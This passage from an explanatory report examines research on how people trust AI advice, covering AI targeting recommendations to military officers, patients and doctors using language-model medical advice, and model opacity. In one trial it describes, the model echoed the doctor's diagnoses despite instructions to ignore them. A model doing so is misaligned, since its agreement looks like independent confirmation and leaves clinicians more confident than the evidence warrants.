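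The experiments and the reports could both be accurate. The same officer might doubt an AI recommendation in a survey, with time to think and no queue of other targets, but quickly approve a similar one on duty. The reader who quoted the passage on Lavender suggested another explanation, that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. These explanations don't show that the reports are true.

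Officers' doubts about individual targets may also do little to limit the total number they approve. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An officer who rejected nine in ten of the system's targets would still approve over 1,800, which is 18 times as many as the human-led process finds. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that armies have shown restraint partly because they could not find and attack every lawful target. Faster systems weaken this limit even if every strike is legal.

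Their argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says, and he leaves open whether armies would have caused much less destruction without these systems. But it suggests that measuring trust one recommendation at a time can miss much of AI's effect on a war.

### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues measured how often people follow wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, looked at pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds, five easier and five harder. In most test rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the cadets could keep or change their answer.

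The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they said it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its advice was right or wrong. For comparison, they used 702 civilians of similar age and education from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, which ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

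In the easier rounds with AI advice, that advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0% of the time. These figures understate automation bias because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues used a model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Even those rates include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI, so its advice couldn't have misled them. During practice, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, wrong advice misled roughly 11% of cadets and 35% of civilians who had started out right, which suggests that cadets were much less susceptible.

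Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. For civilians, the rates were 12.1% with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice. Neither difference was statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues give overall rates about twice as high elsewhere in the paper, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves. The Israeli participants, by contrast, clearly preferred human intelligence. One likely reason is that they were deciding whether to kill people, while the cadets were classifying pictures. Another is that the cadets could look at the aircraft themselves, so they had less need to judge the adviser.

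The cadets did respond to how the adviser's testing was described. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested, while civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' response was sensible given the information they had, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. They might trust a supplier's exaggerated claims in the same way.

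The experiment may also underestimate how much people come to rely on a system they know well. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Participants had only ten rounds with a new adviser, too few to develop the complacency that might come from months with a system that is almost always right.

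### Recounting algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues report far more algorithm aversion than automation bias, with aversion rates of 44.4% among cadets and 45.1% among civilians, but the study's counts do not support these figures. The researchers conclude that people are more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

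The researchers write that they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' percentages seem to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the cadet and the AI agreed. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The paper's percentages are based on 516. The civilian count is also close to the number expected if all such rounds were included, with 1,592 reported and 1,560 expected.

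The AI was right in about half of these easier rounds, or roughly 258 for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues coded 229 of those, almost 90%, as algorithm aversion. If all 229 were real rejections of the AI's advice, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten of those rounds. Guessing would have given them the wrong answer in only five out of ten, and these cadets had scored 77% during practice.

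The likely cause is that Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. Someone who identified an aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would therefore count as rejecting correct advice.

Practice scores allow a rough correction. If 23% of the cadets' first answers were wrong, the AI correctly contradicted them in about 59 rounds. They switched to the right answer in about 29 of those (258 minus 229), so they actually rejected correct advice in about 30. The same calculation for civilians gives about 300 such rejections.

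| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Reported as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated real rejections of right advice | about 30 (6%) | about 300 (19%) |

These estimates are uncertain, because the practice rounds had no time limit and people probably did worse under pressure. If only 60% of the cadets' first answers were correct, for example, they would have rejected correct advice about 74 times, or in 14% of rounds, which is still a third of the published figure.

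The correction changes two of the paper's conclusions. Among cadets, algorithm aversion may have been only slightly more common than automation bias, rather than more than ten times as common, as the published counts indicate. Cadets may also have been less averse than civilians, as Kahn and colleagues had predicted, although their published figures appeared to show no difference. The finding on automation bias does not depend on the faulty count.

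Even the real rejections may not have been mistakes. The AI in this experiment was right about half the time on a question with two possible answers, so its advice was no better than a coin toss. A cadet who ignored it completely would have done better than one who always followed it. The cadets had no way of knowing this, but it means the experiment cannot show how much distrust harms decisions when the AI is accurate.

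### Did training make the difference?

The experiment compared people who had chosen, and been admitted to, a military academy with people who had not. The researchers did not train anyone to judge AI advice and measure the effect, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the experiment as evidence that training works. The article also describes automation bias as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", but the experiment used no chatbot, only a sentence on a screen that attributed an opinion to an AI algorithm.

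West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge. But the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were 72% male and the civilians 43%, and more of the cadets had studied science or engineering. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI errors much more familiar. The cadets were also far better at the task. The civilians' practice score was close to what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer.

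Kahn and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences, including sex and practice scores, and the cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice. But AI background did not predict automation bias in that analysis, which is some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

The earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn suggests a possible reason. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A straight-line analysis can miss a curved relationship like this. Very few of the original participants were in the most knowledgeable group, since only 25 of the 9,000 (0.3%) answered both questions about AI correctly, compared with 14% of the cadets. If the pattern is real, a short introduction to AI could make soldiers more likely to follow bad advice.

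General trust in AI was a poor guide to how much people relied on it. On a scale from 0 to 1, cadets' average trust was 0.61 and civilians' was 0.59, yet cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Their answers to individual questions differed more. Cadets were more likely to find AI exciting and to see many benefits in it, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Cadets' doubts about AI's accuracy seem more likely than a generally negative attitude to have protected them from bad advice, although the experiment did not test this.

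Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the average military today. The cadets were also students in their early twenties, and most will not command a headquarters for many years.

### What senior officers say they would trust

In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. The American military draws its generals and admirals from this group.

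Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary all the listed features of a product or policy at random to work out how much each one affects people's opinions. The officers imagined the Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. Each scenario specified nine features, such as the AI's precision, its degree of autonomy, who regulated it and how many civilians died. Each officer rated nine scenarios from "strong distrust" to "strong trust", and Lushenko converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

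| Feature of the scenario | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision (the lowest level) | 0.59 |
| Humans and AI share control | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Intelligence collection | 0.68 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Most of these averages have a margin of error of about 0.03 or 0.04. Only one is below neutral, by a small amount, so as a group the officers leaned towards trusting AI even when it was fully autonomous. Some were much warier. One wrote that they would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it will be a big part of the future.

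Civilian deaths reduced officers' trust the most. Trust fell by 0.31 between the lowest and highest number of deaths, compared with 0.09 between shared control and full autonomy and 0.11 between maximum and moderate precision. Lushenko's scenarios stated the deaths as an outcome of using the technology. An officer who learns that a system has killed many civilians learns something about how it performs, and may also disapprove of using it. The result therefore doesn't establish that officers, like the Israeli participants, trust AI less when more lives are at risk. The Israeli scenario is a better test of how stakes affect trust in advice, because participants faced expected harm from a strike they could still refuse.

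The officers trusted AI that shared control with a human more than manually operated AI. They objected most strongly to autonomy when the AI's purpose was to carry out strikes. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable".

Lushenko emphasises international oversight, but average trust was almost identical under international and American regulation, and the difference was not statistically significant. Either kind raised trust compared with no regulation. The increase for international rules was about 0.09, almost exactly offsetting the drop in trust caused by full autonomy. He suggests that wider oversight could spread responsibility when something goes wrong, and that approval by Congress could help shield commanders from blame. If so, officers' trust depends partly on who would answer for a failure, which making the system more accurate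 would not change.

Officers' trust did not clearly depend on whether the AI operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether American adversaries also used it. The second result suggests that fear of falling behind China does not make officers trust military AI more, though it may persuade governments to buy it.

Lushenko presents his results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But his scenarios described a battlefield technology, and no officer received advice from it. He argues that attitudes carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests that skeptics could repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone does, the experiment is good evidence about which military technologies officers find acceptable, but weak evidence about how they would treat a language model's recommendation in a headquarters.

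### When people can see the target themselves

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2024), an Australian team led by Boshuijzen-van Burken and Baker asked participants to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Some were helped by vision AI, software that detects, tracks and labels what is on the screen, and others were not. The labels had no significant effect on their choices, for better or worse.

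Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people are confident in what they see. A result like this could also hide a small effect. In an article on the related work, the Australian Army Research Centre notes that most researchers assume people will give an AI's output at least some consideration, and suggests that they may not always do so. It also stresses that the team recorded what participants did in realistic simulations, whereas earlier studies had relied on surveys alone.

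Much of what the participants did in Australia may be explained by confidence in their own eyes rather than distrust of the AI. The same may be true of some of what the cadets did at West Point, where the aircraft was on the screen. But officers who receive a list of targets compiled from thousands of images and intelligence reports usually can't see for themselves what is there. They have to trust the list, find time to check it or refuse to act on it.

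## How do patients and doctors respond to medical advice from language models?

People rate medical advice slightly lower when they think an AI wrote it. When they don't know the source, they rate a language model's answers about as highly as a doctor's, even when doctors consider those answers inaccurate. Doctors using a model have often scored lower than the model alone, but the evidence suggests this is due more to how they used it than to distrust.

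### The fear of being treated as an average case

The best-known explanation of patients' reluctance comes from *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019). Its experiments tested how people choose between human and automated healthcare, though none involved a language model. People were less likely to use automated care and would pay less for it.

The researchers traced this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine is less able than a person to consider a patient's individual characteristics and circumstances. A patient may accept that a system is right for 90% of people and still suspect that she belongs to the other 10%. This fits Qin and colleagues' later finding that people prefer a human when a decision calls for attention to the individual.

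Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. Longoni and colleagues report that it disappeared when they described the care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision. The result for other patients is the most informative, because someone who simply thought machines were less accurate would not want them treating other people either.

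In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, a reply to critics, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) describe this resistance as a preference that people weigh against other considerations when choosing a provider. A patient who dislikes automated care may still choose it if it is accurate enough. Uniqueness neglect is not the only cause of the resistance. People also resist medical AI because they overestimate how well they understand human doctors' decisions, according to Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*.

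### What the AI label does

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) had all participants read the same four exchanges between a patient and an online adviser, to isolate the effect of the believed source. The exchanges were about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted all the answers, and a doctor had edited and checked them. The researchers told some participants that a doctor had written the answers, others that an AI had, and the rest that both had.

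The first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. They rated the advice more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) when it was labeled as coming from a doctor than when it was labeled as coming from AI, but no easier to understand. The second study, with 1,230 people representative of the British population, found the same pattern. People were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved (d of at least 0.31). These effects are a little larger than the average aversion of 0.19 that Zehnle and colleagues found for healthcare AI of all kinds.

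Adding a doctor's name to the AI's did not help, whereas Longoni and colleagues found that resistance disappears when AI only supports a human. In the second study, Reis and colleagues described a chatbot whose answers a doctor reviewed and revised, while Longoni and colleagues described a human who made the decision. The results may differ because patients care more about who makes the decision than about who checks the AI's answers.

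The results are also hard to explain by uniqueness neglect, because participants were judging advice to other people, and Longoni and colleagues had found no resistance in that case. Perhaps participants imagined themselves as the patient, as instructed, or perhaps the AI label puts people off for other reasons too.

*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests additional reasons for distrust. In the experiment, 1,276 adults judged a doctor who was described as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or whose description did not mention AI. Average willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 when AI was not mentioned, 3.16 for diagnostic AI and 3.32 for administrative AI. Fear of being treated as an average case is a poor explanation for the drop with administrative AI, because software that handles a doctor's paperwork does not decide anyone's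 treatment. The experiment did not single out language models.

People's trust in medical advice can depend more on what it recommends than on who gives it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), participants found advice more credible when it came from a nurse than from an AI, but this difference was modest compared with the effect of how intuitive the advice seemed. They found counterintuitive advice less credible whatever its source, particularly when the risks were high. This could be dangerous for patients who guess wrong about a serious symptom, because they need advice that contradicts their guess.

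All these results are ratings rather than measures of behaviour. At the end of their second study, Reis and colleagues let participants save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. About 19% did so in both the doctor and AI groups, and 23% did so when the service combined the two. The differences were not statistically significant. Saving a link takes one click and no commitment, so it shows curiosity about the service rather than readiness to follow its advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), a review of six studies, describes an experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues in which higher risk reduced people's stated trust in AI more than their actual reliance on it.

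### When patients don't know who wrote the answer

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how convincing a model's answers are without a label. They took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, an online service where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors judged the model's answers, and the researchers classified 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They then ran three experiments with about 100 people each.

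In the first, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time, as expected by chance. In the second, people judged the answers' quality without any information about their source.

| Answer written by | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
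| A doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The model's accurate answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' for validity and trustworthiness. Its less accurate answers did not score significantly differently from the doctors' on any of the three measures. Shekar and colleagues conclude that people trust inaccurate medical advice from AI too much.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. An answer counted as low accuracy if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some answers in that group may not have been wrong. The doctors also knew they were judging an AI. Three of them also rated the HealthTap doctors' answers, and they scored the AI's answers significantly lower than the doctors'. Six other doctors who did not know the source of the answers found no significant difference. The groups were small and had different members, but the comparison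 suggests that the original judges may have rated GPT-3 too harshly.

Some of the human answers were also hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the model's. People who preferred GPT-3 to these answers might not have preferred it to a careful doctor.

In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues assigned labels at random, which mostly had little effect, but people trusted the model's accurate answers more when those answers were labeled as a doctor's. That agrees with Reis and colleagues, and the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Reis and colleagues changed only the label, so they measured the effect of the stated source. Shekar and colleagues' second experiment compared different texts without labels, so it measured how well each was written.

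A patient using a chatbot is affected by both the fluency of the answer and the knowledge that an AI wrote it. In Shekar and colleagues' data, accurate AI answers were rated about 0.4 standard deviations more trustworthy than doctors' answers. In Reis and colleagues' first study, the AI label lowered ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but good writing could plausibly make up for the label. Neither team's participants were ill, and none had to act on what they read.

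### Members of the public using a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios. Participants said which conditions might be responsible and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

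Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. They chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

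The conversations show that communication problems, rather than distrust, explain much of why users missed answers the models could give. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they received the whole scenario. That gap of about 26 percentage points reflects conversations in which the model never mentioned a relevant condition, so users had no such advice to reject.

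Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

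The score fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. This drop looks more like distrust because people left out correct suggestions, though they may have been unable to tell which ones were correct. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. People's final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions as a whole.

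Someone who randomly picks, on average, 1.33 of 2.21 suggestions keeps each one about 60% of the time. If a relevant condition comes up in 69% of conversations, that person will name it in about 41%. By this rough calculation, most of the second loss could occur without anyone distrusting the model. Some distrust may account for the rest, but the averages do not show how many people deliberately rejected the model's advice.

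Users judged the model's advice in different ways. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which is a poor reason to trust it. Another seems to have withheld information so they could test the model's suggestions against it later, a sensible way to check an unfamiliar source of advice.

The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, and current models are much more capable. Better models might ask for missing symptoms or give more consistent advice. Bean and colleagues leave open whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better decisions by real users, and their results are a reason for caution. When language models played the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did.

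### Doctors who scored lower than the model

Doctors gained little from using a model in the first well-known trial, even though they should avoid many of these problems because they know which symptoms to mention and can judge a suggested diagnosis. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work on up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the other half, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated difference between the two groups of doctors was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, which allows for a modest benefit but not a large one.

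Distrust is one possible explanation. Clinicians seem to value advice more when they think a human wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), mental health clinicians were about as accurate as chance when guessing whether an expert or an AI had written psychological advice, but they rated advice higher when they thought an expert had written it. This is weaker evidence than an experiment with randomly assigned labels would provide, since clinicians may have attributed advice to an expert because they liked it.

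In Goh and colleagues' trial, chat logs survived for 22 of 25 doctors. All 22 used GPT-4, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. This remains a hypothesis because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial did not measure why the doctors failed to match the model.

The doctors may instead have used the model badly. They got no training in writing prompts, and only 16% used ChatGPT at least weekly. When the model worked alone, the researchers gave it the full text of each case and a prompt they had refined through repeated testing. GPT-4 scored 92% under those conditions, and the answers the doctors saw may have been much worse.

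The scoring could also have favoured the model. The final diagnosis earned at most 2 of 19 points. Most of the rest were for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each, and an omission scored zero. A language model can easily fill in every part of such a form, which is tedious for a doctor, and the doctors spent about nine minutes on each case. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of doing better, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8, so it is unclear from this trial whether the model helped. Scoring does not fully explain the result, though, because doctors with GPT-4 could have copied its lists and earned the same points.

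A companion trial makes it less likely that general distrust was the main cause. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care in five cases. The trial also used GPT-4, took place at the same three institutions, and began at about the same time. Doctors with access to the model scored higher than those without it. If doctors had simply distrusted GPT-4, it should not have helped them here either.

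### Changing how doctors use the model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors the same cases, scored in the same way, and a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a clinician. A member of the research team showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case. The doctor and the model each gave an assessment, and the model then compared the two and criticized each diagnosis.

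Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the model, and 85% when they saw the model's answer first. The model alone averaged 87%. Seeing the model's answer first closed 10 points of the 12-point gap between the model and doctors without it, whereas doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial closed only 2 points of an 18-point gap. A more capable model is unlikely to explain the difference, because the model scored slightly higher alone in the earlier trial.

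This is the best evidence that poor use of the tool held doctors back in 2023. The researchers reminded the doctors that the model could make mistakes and encouraged them to challenge it, rather than trying to win their trust. But the trials being compared were a year apart, and doctors had changed in that time. Among Everett and colleagues' participants, 39% used generative AI at least weekly. People who volunteer for such a study probably also like AI more than most doctors do, and 91% were open to using it for complex reasoning before they began. Seeing the model's answers compared with their own may also have made the doctors more willing to trust it.

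The 75% baseline came from the answers that one group of doctors gave before consulting the model, so part of their improvement may reflect a second look at the case. After they consulted it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Another drawback of asking the model second was that it sometimes followed the doctor's suggestions despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, and 3% of the time when the model answered first. A doctor who takes the model's agreement as independent confirmation will be more confident than the evidence warrants.

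The largest improvement was in a trial in Pakistan, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The 58 doctors who completed the trial had first been trained in AI, including how to use language models. Doctors with access to a model averaged 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The model was GPT-4o, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial.

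| Trial | Model | Doctors without it | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Pakistan | GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

Both groups in Pakistan had the training, so the trial measures only the benefit of access to GPT-4o among trained doctors. The doctors without the model also scored far lower than their American counterparts, which left more room for improvement. Even so, the doctors with access relied on the model enough to improve greatly, which is hard to reconcile with strong distrust. They still scored 11.5 points below the model itself.

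### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Doctors who follow a model more often will score higher in trials where it is usually right, whether or not they can recognise its mistakes. To test whether training protects doctors from bad advice, researchers therefore have to include bad advice in the trial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did this with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the doctors worked on six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group got suggestions without errors, and the other got suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious mistakes.

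About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the model, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower. Training evidently did not fully protect them from bad advice. However, the comparison combines the effect of receiving harmful advice with the effect of missing out on helpful advice. A doctor who spotted and ignored every planted mistake would still tend to score lower than one who received correct advice. A third group with no model would have shown how much of the difference was due to automation bias.

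*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a possible remedy with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All 72 doctors had training in AI and could see ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

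Qazi and colleagues describe the cues as a nudge that helps doctors match their scrutiny to the model's accuracy. The traffic light probably helped more than the model's score on a standard test, because it gave doctors information about which recommendations to doubt. The researchers had made half of the recommendations wrong, so a good test score would have encouraged doctors to trust the model too much.

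## Does not knowing how a model works make people distrust it?

Not knowing how a model works probably reduces people's trust in it. People say they want to know how an AI reaches its answers, and they accept its decisions more readily after an explanation. But they also trust doctors and medicines they don't understand, and there is little sign that explanations help them tell good AI decisions from bad ones. Most of the evidence concerns other kinds of AI, so applying it to language models is partly guesswork.

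### Why a language model is a black box

People call a system a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out but not how one leads to the other. An ordinary computer program usually isn't a black box. To flag possible meningitis, a programmer might write a rule that triggers a warning when a patient has a fever and a stiff neck. Anyone who reads the code can find that rule, dispute it or change it.

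A language model turns a question into lists of numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called parameters, to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the parameters slightly, over and over, so that the predictions improve. Nobody chooses their values, and no line of code or single parameter contains a rule that a stiff neck may be a sign of meningitis. What the model has learned about meningitis is spread across many parameters, which also contribute to its answers on tax law and football.

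Developers can look up every one of these numbers, but they would learn little about what the numbers mean together. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which would take about 5,500 years to read at one per second.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguished three kinds of opacity, using examples such as spam filters and credit scoring:

- **Secrecy:** a company or state knows how its system works but won't tell others.
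- **Lack of technical knowledge:** the information is there, but most people can't read it.
- **Complexity:** the mathematics of machine learning, at the scale that makes it useful, doesn't match the way people reason, so even experts with full access can't follow it.

All three apply to most commercial language models. Publishing a model's parameters removes much of the secrecy, and a course in machine learning helps with the lack of knowledge. But a doctor would not learn from either why the model suggested one diagnosis over another.

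Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if an expert could understand each part but has no time to trace so many connections, especially when a new version may arrive within weeks. It is opaque in principle if nobody can work out what its internal layers mean. Wood and Rebera consider language models opaque in both ways.

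### From opacity to distrust

The main reason to distrust an opaque system is that its failures are hard to predict. Someone who knows the rule a system follows can work out where it will fail; for example, the meningitis alarm will miss patients who have no fever. Users of a language model have to go by its record, which shows how often it has been wrong but not which answer will be wrong next. In the earlier example of 100 cases, knowing when to overrule the model led to eight more right answers than always following it, but that is hard to know when the model is opaque.

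Wood and Rebera argue that opacity can make a system unpredictable and lower its users' trust, but they don't test this claim.

People can learn to predict a system without understanding it. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that soldiers and doctors should at first treat opaque AI somewhat as handlers treat working dogs. A handler can't see how a dog picks out the smell of explosives, but learns from long practice when to trust it. The analogy fits a narrow system better than a language model, because a dog has one job. A language model may get questions about both contract law and drug doses, and experience with its answers on one is little help in judging its answers on the other.

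In war, the argument takes a legal form, because an attack is lawful only if commanders can roughly foresee its effects. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, applies the argument to three rules of international humanitarian law. The rule of distinction requires commanders to tell military targets from civilians, which can require an honest judgment about whether a particular person is taking part in the fighting. Proportionality requires them to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which changes as the campaign does. The rule of precautions requires them to verify targets. Sullivan argues that commanders will struggle to follow these rules if they don't know what information the AI based its recommendation on and how much weight it gave each piece.

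This argument supports showing commanders the evidence more strongly than it supports making them understand the model. Commanders don't know how a human analyst's brain recognises a rocket launcher in a satellite photograph either, but they can ask the analyst to point to it. Wood and Rebera give the example of an opaque system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. An operator who watches the footage can see that he has no weapon and overrule the system without learning why it went wrong. The Israeli result, in which more detailed information closed the gap between AI and human intelligence, may have a similar explanation.

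The argument is much stronger when nobody can inspect the evidence directly. A system might infer from thousands of phone records that someone is a militant, and a commander couldn't confirm this by checking any single record. An autonomous weapon might fire before anyone has looked at the evidence.

Commanders also need to know what a system doesn't take into account. Wood describes a targeting system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but never checks whether civilians are nearby. Following the psychologists Malle and Ullman, he separates trust that a system is capable and reliable from moral trust, which is trust that it is sincere and ethical. A perfect record of hitting vehicles would justify only the first kind. If the system were a hand-written program, its designers could tell the commander that it doesn't check for civilians. The developers of a language model can't give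 such a definite answer, because training, rather than a designer, determined which features of a situation affect its output.

### Do people understand human decisions any better?

People may hold AI to a standard that human experts don't meet. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) asked people how well they understood the way a doctor or a specialised algorithm (not a language model) checks for skin cancer. Participants then tried to explain the process and rated their understanding again. Trying to explain something tends to show people how little they know about it. The ratings fell further for the doctor than for the algorithm, which suggests that participants understood neither process well but had overestimated their understanding of the doctor more.

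This illusion that they understood the doctor's decisions better made participants more reluctant to use the algorithm. Brief descriptions of how the algorithm works made people more willing to use it, and the same approach worked in online advertisements for a skin cancer app.

People therefore prefer human doctors partly because they overestimate how well they understand their doctor compared with the algorithm. Those who discover that they don't understand their doctor could reasonably trust the algorithm more or the doctor less. The descriptions made people keener to use the algorithm but didn't give them a way to recognise its mistakes.

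The comparison is partly right, though. Patients may not be able to say how a doctor reads a mole, but they know that doctors get tired, rush, and see what they expect to see. Language models can fail in stranger ways, and patients have less experience with them.

Defenders of using AI in court make the same comparison, pointing out that a judge's thinking is inscrutable too. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, answers them on grounds of procedural fairness. Many legal systems require judges to hear both sides and give reasons that a higher court can review. Those duties protect the losing side even if judges are wrong about their own motives. A court that used a language model would need equivalent protections, and the reasons a model writes for its own answers raise further problems.

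### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

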